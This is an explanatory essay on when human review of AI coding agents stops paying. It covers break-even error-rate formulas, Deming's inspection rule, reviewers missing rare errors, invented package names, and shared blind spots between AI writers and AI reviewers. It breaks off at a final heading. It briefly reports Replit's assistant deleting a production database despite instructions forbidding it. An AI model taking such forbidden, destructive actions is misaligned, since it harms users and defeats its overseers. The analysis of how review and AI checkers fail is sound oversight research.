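# When AI agents become reliable enough that human review no longer pays

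## What human review of AI agents is, and the argument that it stops paying

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as changing code, sending messages or driving a car. In human review, a person examines an agent's action or output before it takes effect and can stop or correct it. Firms pay for review because some of the mistakes agents make are expensive. Reviewers' time is expensive too, and as agents make fewer mistakes, each check prevents less loss. At some error rate, a check costs a firm more than it saves. Some researchers think routine programming has already reached that point. Others accept this argument but worry that nobody would be looking for the remaining mistakes.

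Programming is a convenient running example. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. A tool that only autocompletes code does not count. Given a bug report, such an agent edits the files, runs the tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. An engineer reads the pull request and either merges it, which makes the changes live, or sends it back.

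### Where a person can step in

Reading finished work before release, as this engineer does, is one of four common arrangements. Another is approval of each action, in which the agent pauses before any step that might matter, such as deleting a file, and waits for a person to approve it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a lighter version, in which the agent runs alone and stops only at a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Approval gives a person the most control but is the slowest arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that at high volume people start approving actions without checking them, and that nobody can approve every action of an agent working through a long task.

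A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. At the most autonomous level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch and no other means of involvement. Or a person can audit a sample of tasks afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, and those developers talked most about reading finished work. They rarely watched an agent in progress, perhaps because they had cut their tasks into pieces so small that the agent finished quickly. (Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did, so this may partly be one company's habit.)

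These arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes being *in* the loop, where the process produces no output without the person, from being *on* the loop, where the process runs by default and the person can change the result. Pull requests pile up when the engineer who reads them takes a day off, but an agent keeps working when the person watching it is away.

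Review must also come before an action to prevent it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking permission after an irreversible act "notification rather than control". Likewise, an audit can show a firm how often its agents go wrong, but only after the faulty changes are live. The claim that review stops paying is therefore about approving actions and reading work before release. Audits and monitoring might still catch mistakes, or at least limit the damage, after that review has ended.

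### Three rates

The error rate, p, is the share of an agent's tasks that contain a mistake before any check. The catch rate, d, is the share of those mistakes that a check finds and corrects. The delivered error rate is the share of tasks that still contain a mistake when they take effect, which is p without review and p(1 − d) with it. If the agent submits 1,000 changes a month, 40 of them are faulty, and the engineer catches 30 of the 40, then p is 4%, d is 75%, and the delivered error rate is 0.04 × (1 − 0.75) = 1%.

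Now let the agent improve tenfold, so that 4 changes in 1,000 are faulty. An engineer who stays just as alert reads the same 1,000 changes and catches 3 mistakes instead of 30. (Whether anyone stays as alert with so little to find is another matter.)

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, multiplies these rates by the volume of work, V. The number of mistakes that slip past review is Vp(1 − d), which can grow while the error rate falls. For example, 1,000 changes at a 4% error rate contain 40 mistakes, but 10,000 changes at 1% contain 100, so more slip past if review catches the same share. The number of mistakes that the institution sees is Vpd. If an engineer reports very few mistakes, the agent may be very good or the engineer may have stopped looking, and a manager cannot tell which from the count alone. Naito has patent offices and courts in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to a software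 team.

### Redundant, useless, safe to remove

People who say human review is obsolete may mean any of three things. Review is economically redundant if it costs the firm more than it saves. It is useless if it catches nothing. It is safe to remove if nothing serious would get through without it.

The improved agent makes 4 faulty changes in every 1,000. If each review takes $25 of an engineer's time, reviewing 1,000 changes a month costs the firm $25,000 and catches three of the four faulty ones. Unless those three would have cost the firm more than $25,000 in total, review no longer pays, even though it still catches most faults. This calculation doesn't show that review is safe to remove, because it covers only the firm's own losses in an average month.

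Review can be useless even when reviewers are active. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing an agent. The participants ran tests and looked over what the agent had made, but none of this gave them the evidence they needed to find a silent defect, meaning one that causes no visible failure. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. That kind of checking catches almost no silent defects, so a firm could drop it and let through hardly any more than before. This wouldn't mean the agent's work was safe, because the defects were already getting through.

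A useless check may be worth repairing, since the agent's mistakes may still be frequent and costly. Repair wouldn't help a redundant check, which already works as intended but costs more than its findings are worth.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes two arguments without separating them. The economic argument is that human review finds less as agents improve while its cost stays the same, and that for routine changes the point where cost exceeds benefit "has already been reached". The other argument is that a human reading agent-written code provides "no genuine assurance", because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. This second argument would hold even if agents were getting worse. It supports better checking at least as well as it supports less human checking, and Monperrus does want AI reviewers to replace the engineer.

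### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Agents' error rates are falling.
2. A check is worth the errors it catches times what those errors would have cost.
3. The cost of a check does not fall as fast.
4. Firms drop checks that lose money.

So firms drop review.

5. The failures that remain are rare, correlated or novel.
6. Something other than human review will catch them.

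So dropping review is safe.

The first four premises are about what firms will do, and someone can accept them all and still think the result would be a disaster. Both camps also more or less accept premise 5, but they disagree about premise 6.

There is good evidence that error rates are falling. Monperrus reports that the best systems went from solving under 2% of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real reported problems in open-source Python projects, to over 70% in roughly two years. But reliability involves more than the success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a reworded instruction, and whether its stated confidence matches its record. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose but reliability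 improved only slightly. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have changed. The paper also notes that a success rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted file equally. It cites the AI assistant of Replit, a programming platform, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

That matters for premise 2, which is close to a definition but depends on the average loss from a mistake. If an agent stops making small mistakes before large ones, its error rate falls faster than the losses it causes, and checking its work remains more valuable than the error rate suggests. Premise 2 also leaves out the other benefits of review, such as engineers learning a codebase by reading one another's changes. Monperrus answers that agents can write explanations on demand, but concedes that teams may lose some of the informal conversation through which they pass on unwritten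 knowledge.

On premise 3, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. There is some evidence that agents' work takes more effort per item to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers can reduce this effort, as several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did by reading the test results instead of the code, but they then catch only the errors that the tests catch.

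A firm can also spend less by checking less of the work, if it can tell which parts need checking. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, treats the share of output that a person must still inspect as more commercially relevant than accuracy. That share can differ between systems that are almost equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

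Firms are not always free to act on premise 4, even though it seems obvious as a claim about profit and Catalini and colleagues expect that deploying unverified systems will become "privately rational". The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) starts from the same rapid progress but draws a different economic conclusion, that review is now the most valuable skill in software because the hard part has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. Osmani thinks the right amount of review depends on the developer's situation, since a solo developer with no users has a different problem from a team with a ten-year-old application. Practice also varies. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites research in which most AI-generated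 pull requests had no human review, and notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve them.

### The failures that remain

Developers find and fix the mistakes that occur often and that their tests can detect. The failures that remain tend to be those this process cannot catch, and they fall into three overlapping kinds.

An agent's track record may not include any rare failures. If an agent wipes a database once in 100,000 changes, a firm that has merged 5,000 of its changes has about a 95% chance of never having seen it happen.

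Correlated failures share a cause, so they affect many tasks at once, or both an agent and its checker. For example, an agent that misreads a date format may make the same mistake in all forty changes that involve billing, and a reviewing agent that runs on the same model may approve all forty.

A novel failure is a kind that has not appeared in the track record and that the tests don't check for. For example, a firm could switch to a new payment library and find that the agent's code now charges customers twice when a payment is retried. No test checks for this because the old library blocked duplicate charges automatically.

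A single failure can be rare, correlated and novel. Language models that write code sometimes call for a software package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name on a public registry, unless the registry's rules prevent it, and put malware behind it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 pieces of code from five models by four companies. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same rate as for the better commercial models of 2024. Most of these errors are harmless, because the installation fails when it finds no package. Attacks are rare. Only about 1% of the invented names acquired a real package within six months, and Churilov found one with malware behind it. The errors are also correlated, since all five models invented the same 104 names, so a writing agent and a reviewing agent from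 different companies could both accept one. An attack is novel on the day it happens, because the same name did nothing before and the record contains only failed installations.

Premise 6, that something else will catch such failures, is the most disputed of the six. Possible safeguards include automated tests, AI reviewers, monitoring of live systems and the ability to undo a change. Monperrus relies most on AI reviewers, and requires several of them, running on different models, to agree before a change goes live. But Monperrus still keeps people for high-risk changes, and accepts that a model family may overlook in review the same weaknesses it tends to write. Catalini and colleagues think this danger is general, because an agent and an AI auditor that share the same assumptions will share blind spots, and their agreement will produce false confidence.

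Naito objects that a probabilistic checker must itself be checked. But that seems to apply equally to human reviewers, who are also fallible and whose decisions firms do not always check. How much the checker's mistakes overlap with the writer's matters more. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) offers only indirect evidence on this. Across 3,109 pull requests from coding agents, developers merged 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed, and the AI comments were often noise. But merging does not show that a change is free of defects, and people may have chosen to review the more promising changes.

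Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release cannot cover every failure. They add that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors either, and they want people to oversee the agent while it runs. So to make a case for keeping the engineer, someone who rejects premise 6 must also argue that the engineer would have caught the failure. In the package case, the engineer would have had to stop and look up one plausible name in a list of dependencies.

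## The break-even error rate for a human check

At the break-even error rate, p*, a check saves exactly what it costs. Let c be the cost of checking one task and L the average loss from an error that gets through. With an error rate of p and a catch rate of d, each check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, and it pays if that product is greater than c. Setting the two equal and dividing by d × L gives:

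p* = c / (d × L)

Suppose a check costs $20, which buys 16 minutes from an engineer who costs the firm $75 an hour. The engineer catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the firm $2,000. Then p* is 20 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 1.7%. If the agent gets 5% of tasks wrong, each check prevents $60 of losses on average, three times its cost. At 0.5% it prevents $6, and the firm loses $14 on every change the engineer reads. (This holds d at 60% throughout, although reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If d fell to 30%, p* would double.)

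If an uncaught error costs $200,000, as it might in a change to a payment system, p* falls to about 0.017%, or one task in 6,000. For the agent with a 0.5% error rate, a check is no longer worth its cost on ordinary work, but on these tasks it saves about thirty times its cost on average. Human review therefore remains worthwhile for longer on high-stakes work, perhaps for many generations of agents.

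Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and points out that no single threshold suits fields with different stakes. Lonkar's formula differs in using a separate number for the error rate after review, which need not fall as the software improves. If reviewed work always had a 2% error rate, which is what a 60% catch rate leaves when p is 5%, the break-even rate in the example would be 3% instead of 1.7%.

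### The numbers that go in

L is the hardest input to estimate. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, an article on factory inspection, Baudin (2017) finds no fault with the logic of an equivalent formula but notes that most of the cost of accepting a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. If a firm's estimate of L is ten times too low, its p* is ten times too high, and it will drop review far too early.

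It can help to solve for L instead. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $20 check pays only if an uncaught error costs more than 20 / (0.005 × 0.6), or about $6,700. A manager who can't name the average loss may still be sure whether it is above $6,700. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends this approach for AI-assisted work generally and measures the loss in minutes. If a 16-minute check would catch three errors in every 1,000 tasks, skipping it saves time as long as an error takes less than about 89 hours to clean up. One can also solve for the cost of the check, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) does for ambiguous cases that software passes to human experts. In the running example, a firm should pay at most $60 for a check at a 5% error rate and $6 at 0.5%.

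The $20 check in the example is cheap for professional work. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks, on which an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. At $75 an hour, that review costs $136, and with d and L unchanged the break-even error rate would be above 11%. Lonkar notes that the simple rule also leaves out the cost of delay, such as when a finished change sits in a queue for a day before the engineer's 16-minute review.

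### Wrong corrections

A reviewer can also make correct work wrong. An engineer might break a correct date comparison while trying to fix it, or reject a correct change because its style is unfamiliar. Lonkar wants firms to measure how often this happens, along with the errors that reviewers catch and miss.

Suppose reviewers spoil 1% of correct outputs, at a cost of $500 each. That adds about $5 to the cost of every check, so review must now save $25 per task to break even. If w is the share of correct outputs that review spoils and s is the cost of each, the formula becomes

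p* = (c + w × s) / (d × L + w × s)

and p* rises from 1.7% to about 2.1%.

With this small change, review loses money below an error rate of about 0.4% even if engineers' time is free (c = 0). At an error rate of 0.1%, a thousand free reviews would on average catch 0.6 errors, saving $1,200, and spoil about ten good outputs, costing $5,000. In the simple version of the formula, free review is always worth having.

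The 1% is only an illustration, and how often reviewers really spoil good work has to be measured. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in businesses, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Some of that shortfall presumably comes from people overruling an AI that was right. But some comes from people accepting wrong answers, which would count as a low catch rate and not as wrong corrections, and the average doesn't separate the two. How a team handles disagreements probably matters too. If an engineer sends a change back with a question, someone can reply that the code was right, and the firm then loses only some time.

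### The jump in delivered errors

At the break-even point, the firm's average cost per task is the same with or without review. In the example (leaving wrong corrections aside), a reviewed task costs $20 for the check plus an average of $13.33 for the errors that slip past it, while an unreviewed task costs an average of $33.33 in errors. However, 0.67% of reviewed tasks still contain an error when they take effect, compared with 1.67% of unreviewed tasks.

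The delivered error rate rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − d), which is 2.5 here. Followed as the agent improves, the firm's cheapest choice looks like this:

| Agent's error rate | Loss a $20 check prevents | Cheaper choice | Delivered error rate | Firm's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60.00 | Review | 2.0% | $60.00 |
| 2% | $24.00 | Review | 0.8% | $36.00 |
| 1.7% | $20.40 | Review | 0.68% | $33.60 |
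| 1.6% | $19.20 | No review | 1.6% | $32.00 |
| 0.5% | $6.00 | No review | 0.5% | $10.00 |

When an upgrade cuts the agent's error rate from 1.7% to 1.6%, the firm saves money by dropping human review, but the errors in its delivered work more than double. They don't return to their earlier level until the agent's own error rate falls below 0.67%.

Firms with good reviewers see the largest proportional jump in delivered errors when they end review. If engineers caught 90% of errors, review would be worth its cost until the error rate fell to 1.1%. Ending it at that point would multiply delivered errors by ten. A user of the firm's software who knew only that the agent had improved would have no reason to expect this.

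The bad stretch might not last long, because a firm gains more from accuracy once nobody is checking. Cutting the agent's error rate by a tenth of a percentage point saves 80 cents a task while engineers review the work, and $2 without review. But Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated from experiments on training AI systems that the last steps towards perfect accuracy cost disproportionately more, so firms often do best by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. On that view, some firms would stop paying for accuracy before they reached p*. They calibrated their model on computer vision. They also found that automation goes further if one provider spreads the development cost over many customers. Most firms that use coding agents buy them from such a provider, so the agents' error rates may keep falling at little cost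 to the firms.

#### When the reviewer can check a little

The jump depends on the check being all or nothing, at a fixed cost of $20. Lijo instead lets the worker choose how many minutes to spend checking. Each further minute is less likely to turn up an error, and the worker stops when another minute is expected to save less than a minute of later work. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and 600 minutes are lost if nobody finds it, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

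In this model, the best check lasts about 12 minutes for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A more accurate AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the errors left in it until its own error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking ends. The error rate of the finished work doesn't jump at that point, because the last checks were so short that they caught almost nothing.

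An engineer's review of a pull request probably falls between the two versions, closer to the fixed-cost one. Before the engineer can find anything wrong, they have to read the bug report and work out what the surrounding code does, which would take more than a minute.

Lijo also tested whether AI reviewers adjust gradually how much they check. One AI model reviewed short AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and it could look up the sources of as many as it liked. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600, so a full check (27 minutes) broke even at an error rate of 4.5%. When the instructions put the drafter's error rate at 2%, the model looked up nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked every figure. Across all the stated rates, 96% of reviews checked everything or nothing, although a single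 lookup caught about a third of the errors that Lijo had planted. So this AI reviewer, whose instructions stated the time for lookups and missed errors, also produced the jump. Lijo draws no conclusion about people.

### More tasks, more errors

The break-even formula applies to a single task, but as agents get cheaper and better, firms give them more tasks. If an agent makes errors on 5% of 1,000 monthly tasks and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 20 get through. If the agent's error rate then falls to 0.5%, and the firm drops review and gives it 100,000 tasks a month, 500 errors get through.

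By the firm's accounts, this is a large improvement. Its cost per task, counting errors and review, has fallen from $60 to $10. Restoring review would cost $2 million a month and prevent $600,000 of losses. But there are 25 times as many faulty changes, and the people who have to live with them may not care that they are a smaller share of the total. Some of the losses will fall on people outside the firm, and its calculation may not count those. The extra 99,000 tasks also presumably benefit someone.

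This can happen even if review continues. Naito imagines an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people write them. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but it still approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

Higher volume also raises the cost of a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more patches. At 16 minutes each, 1,000 reviews a month occupy fewer than two full-time engineers, and 100,000 would occupy about 170. If the firm has only ten, reviewing one change means leaving another unreviewed. A check on a routine task might prevent $6 of losses, while the same 16 minutes on a riskier task would prevent $60. The opportunity cost of the routine check is then $60, whatever the engineer's salary, and p* for routine work rises with the backlog.

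### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this problem decades before software firms did. In *Fuera de crisis* (the Spanish edition of his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*), the statistician W. Edwards Deming considers a manufacturer that builds purchased parts into a product. Inspecting a part on arrival costs k1. If a defective part goes into the product, taking the product apart, repairing it and testing it again costs k2. If a fraction p of the parts are defective, inspecting everything costs k1 per part, and inspecting nothing costs p × k2 per part on average. (The cost of replacing a bad part is the same either way, so it cancels out.) The manufacturer should therefore inspect every part if p is above k1/k2 and none if it is below. Inspecting a fixed share of the parts never costs less than the better of these two options.

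One of Deming's clients, a television maker, was testing every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. About 1.5 in 10,000 were bad, and replacing a bad one later cost $30. Testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1 in 100 (30 cents divided by $30), so the firm was losing nearly 30 cents on each circuit it tested. At 60 circuits a set, that came to almost 10% of the cost of making a television. The engineer in charge had thought the testing was necessary because the supplier lacked the equipment to do it.

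The same defect rate can justify inspection or rule it out, depending on the costs. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) illustrates this with a deck of cards in which every club is a defect, so the defect rate is always 25%. If inspecting a card costs $1 and a missed club costs $10, the break-even rate is 10% and inspection saves money. If inspecting a card costs $2 and a missed club costs $5, the break-even rate is 40% and inspection costs more than it saves.

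Deming's rule is the formula for p* with a perfect inspector, and the result can change when the inspector misses errors. At a New York bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, which gives a break-even rate of 1 in 2,000. The bank made at least one error per 1,000 transactions, so Deming advised checking them all. But he adds that a checker in such work may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If d is one half, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and the case for checking is no longer clear. Deming's remedy was to have two people do the work separately and let a machine compare the results.

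#### What the rule assumes

Deming assumes that the manufacturer tests every finished product before it leaves the plant, and that a bad part always makes that test fail. A firm that stops inspecting parts therefore still finds the bad ones, but later and at greater expense. Human review of an agent's work is often the last check before release, and in that case L has to include any losses an error causes after the customer receives the work. Deming thinks the rule could still work in that case if anyone knew the costs, but he believes the business lost through unhappy customers is impossible to estimate.

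The defect rate must also be stable. Deming insists that a buyer who doesn't know the process should not skip inspection. The buyer needs records showing that defects vary only by chance around a steady average, and must keep checking some of the material to confirm that they still do. If quality swings widely and unpredictably from one side of the break-even rate to the other, the process is in what Deming calls a state of chaos, and the all-or-none rule does not apply. This can happen when a buyer alternates between suppliers of different quality. A firm whose agent runs on a new model every few months, or on whichever model is cheapest that day, is in much the same position.

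A mistaken belief about p is harmful even if the process is steady. Lijo ran a further test in which 30% of the drafts were wrong but the AI reviewer's instructions put the rate at 3%, below its break-even rate. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, none did. By the experiment's own measure, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of damage per brief.

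Firms may also wait a long time for the error rate to fall far enough. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until inspection became unnecessary. Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, examined several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. But in several of these cases the process did not improve enough over a long period, so full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

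Statisticians later proved that the all-or-none result holds for a much wider range of inspection plans, even if inspectors sometimes make mistakes. But the proof assumes that defects are independent and that the total cost is a simple sum over items. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of tasks wrong in most weeks, but 10% in one week out of twenty, because someone has changed a setting it depends on. Its average error rate is about 1%, below the 1.7% at which review pays, so under the rule the firm would check nothing. In the bad week, however, each $20 check would prevent an average of $120 in losses. The case for checking a sample is that errors in the first few checks of the week would give the firm good reason to check everything else.

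The example also shows that a check can be worth more than the error it catches, because the firm learns something about the tasks nobody has checked yet. The formula for p* leaves this out, so it undervalues review wherever the error rate is uncertain or changing. Deming would inspect everything when the defect rate is near the break-even point, where the two policies cost about the same, because full inspection collects information fastest.

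### If checking gets cheaper too

AI also makes checking cheaper, by summarising a change, running extra tests or pointing the engineer to the risky lines, but the calculations so far have kept the cost of a check fixed as the agent improves. Since p* is proportional to c, cutting the cost of a check from $20 to $5 lowers p* from 1.7% to about 0.4%, and reviewing the agent with a 0.5% error rate pays again. If the cost of a check and the error rate both fell tenfold, review would be exactly as worthwhile as before, so review stops paying only if error rates fall faster than the cost of checking.

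*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster, but their judgements were no more accurate. In the formula, this lowers c and leaves d unchanged, so review would stay worthwhile at lower error rates. Users were also more confident, which is worrying if confident people check the next task less carefully.

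Catalini and colleagues would reply that a check can't cost less than the reviewer's time. They note that the first AI products to spread, such as chat and short pieces of code, produced output that people can verify in seconds, and that agents are now taking on longer work. The example supports their point for ordinary tasks. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check prevents $1.20 of losses, which covers less than a minute of the engineer's time. At 0.01%, it covers about six seconds, which is too short to review a code change. For the $200,000 errors, a check at 0.01% still covers almost ten minutes, so better tools could keep people reviewing high-stakes work for a long time.

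A cheaper check may also be worse. Deming's test is to put 200 items through both the old method and the cheap one and count the disagreements. In the running example, a $5 check saves $3,000 over 200 tasks compared with the $20 one. If it misses just two errors that the full check would have caught, the firm loses $4,000, which is more than it saved. With so few errors to count, 200 tasks may not be enough to show whether the cheap check is good enough. If doubt remains after further testing, Deming advises staying with the old method.

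A cheap check can also serve as a filter, so that people read only what it flags. Deming gives an example in which a full test costs $1.20 and a cheap one 10 cents. If the cheap test clears 60% of the parts, the average cost falls to 58 cents. But this is safe only if the cheap test never clears a part that the full test would have rejected, and an AI filter is unlikely to be that good. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI that flags suspect cases in the US food-benefit programme for people to correct. In the simulation's standard settings, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and people correct 80% of the flagged errors, so together they fix 64% of the detectable errors. A fifth of the flags are false alarms, which still take up reviewers' time.

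Even with a perfect detection rate, the AI would miss the types of error it cannot detect. In the simulation, ordinary review of the unflagged cases could still find those. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if only the flagged cases were reviewed, and 25 met it with ordinary review added. A firm saves money by dropping these extra checks, since each costs as much as ever and most find no errors.

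## Why reviewers catch less when errors are rare

The running example kept the catch rate, d, at 60% however rarely the agent made errors. If d falls to 30% as errors become rarer, the break-even error rate doubles to 3.3%, so review stops paying while the agent still makes quite a lot of mistakes.

If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, review loses value faster than the agent improves. Suppose the engineer catches 60% of errors when the agent gets 5% of tasks wrong, but only 30% when it gets 2% wrong. The agent's error rate has fallen to two-fifths of what it was, but the loss each check prevents has fallen to one-fifth, from $60 to $12. A manager who measured the catch rate when errors were common would estimate that each check prevents $24 in losses and keep paying $20 for it.

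Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare because they are worse at noticing things they seldom see, or because they have less reason to look. These causes have different remedies.

### Searching for rare things

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, a perceptual problem psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, people missed 7% of the targets when half the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

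Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe's group later gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-rayed bags, with weapons rare in every set but the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners spotted weapons better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

The best evidence from ordinary working conditions comes from breast-cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting and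 missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six.

The six also knew that the second reading was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference. Evans and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap, since people should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved.

In the break-even formula, a catch rate that falls from 88% to 70% raises p* by only about a quarter, a much milder effect than the halving in the example above. The drop may be steeper for errors rarer than 1 in 100. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items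 Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less at stake than radiologists, but the result depended on how rare each kind of item was, which probably matters when people review agents' work too. An engineer who corrects formatting slips every day could still be very bad at noticing a rare change that gives every user administrator rights.

#### A higher threshold

When the thing people are looking for is rare, the main change seems to be that they want more evidence before reporting it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. So an engineer could catch more errors by becoming more suspicious, but would also send back more correct changes, which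 causes problems of its own.

The average is probably somewhat too high, because the smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Most of the studies also set prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, where a very good agent's error rate would be.

The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Engineers rarely get this feedback on a pull request, and Caruso and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect for work without it. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items did the opposite and broadened a category as examples of it became scarce. So an engineer who rarely sees a real bug might start rejecting changes over naming and style. But the radiologists still missed more of the inserted cancers at work, even though nobody told them about the ones they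 had missed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, from 2013, found no extra misses for rare lesions among radiologists or novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined several people's judgements of each image and found that the group also missed more as targets became rarer. Combining judgements usually reduced misses, but at a prevalence of 10% it could increase them, because individuals were already missing more than half. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently and the majority decides, the group misses about 65%. (If any one of them can block a change, it misses only about 22%, but the firm then has to deal with everybody's false alarms.)

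### People checking AI output

Most of these experiments used letters, bags or X-rays, and reading code or a legal letter is a different kind of task. Catch rates are also low in the experiments on AI output, though rarity isn't always the reason.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors the researchers planted, and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

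*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Errors in 30% of suggestions are not rare, so the low-prevalence effect can't explain much of this drop. The radiologists may have trusted the system because its first ten suggestions were right, and an agent with a 1% error rate would also get its first ten answers right about nine times in ten.

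Reviewers may also fail to notice when an AI gets worse. In a November 2026 experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an AI advising 48 participants became less reliable as the session went on. Six participants mentioned the decline afterwards, and when the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed it. This is a problem for a firm that relies on its reviewers to tell it when a new model or a changed setting has raised the error rate again.

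The type of error also seems to matter. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, from June 2026, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a person had. When the score was too lenient, the label made no difference.

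A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts, but most of what a good agent asks to do deserves approval. To judge its reviewers, a firm needs to know what share of bad requests they catch, and it can't work that out from approvals.

#### People and AI together

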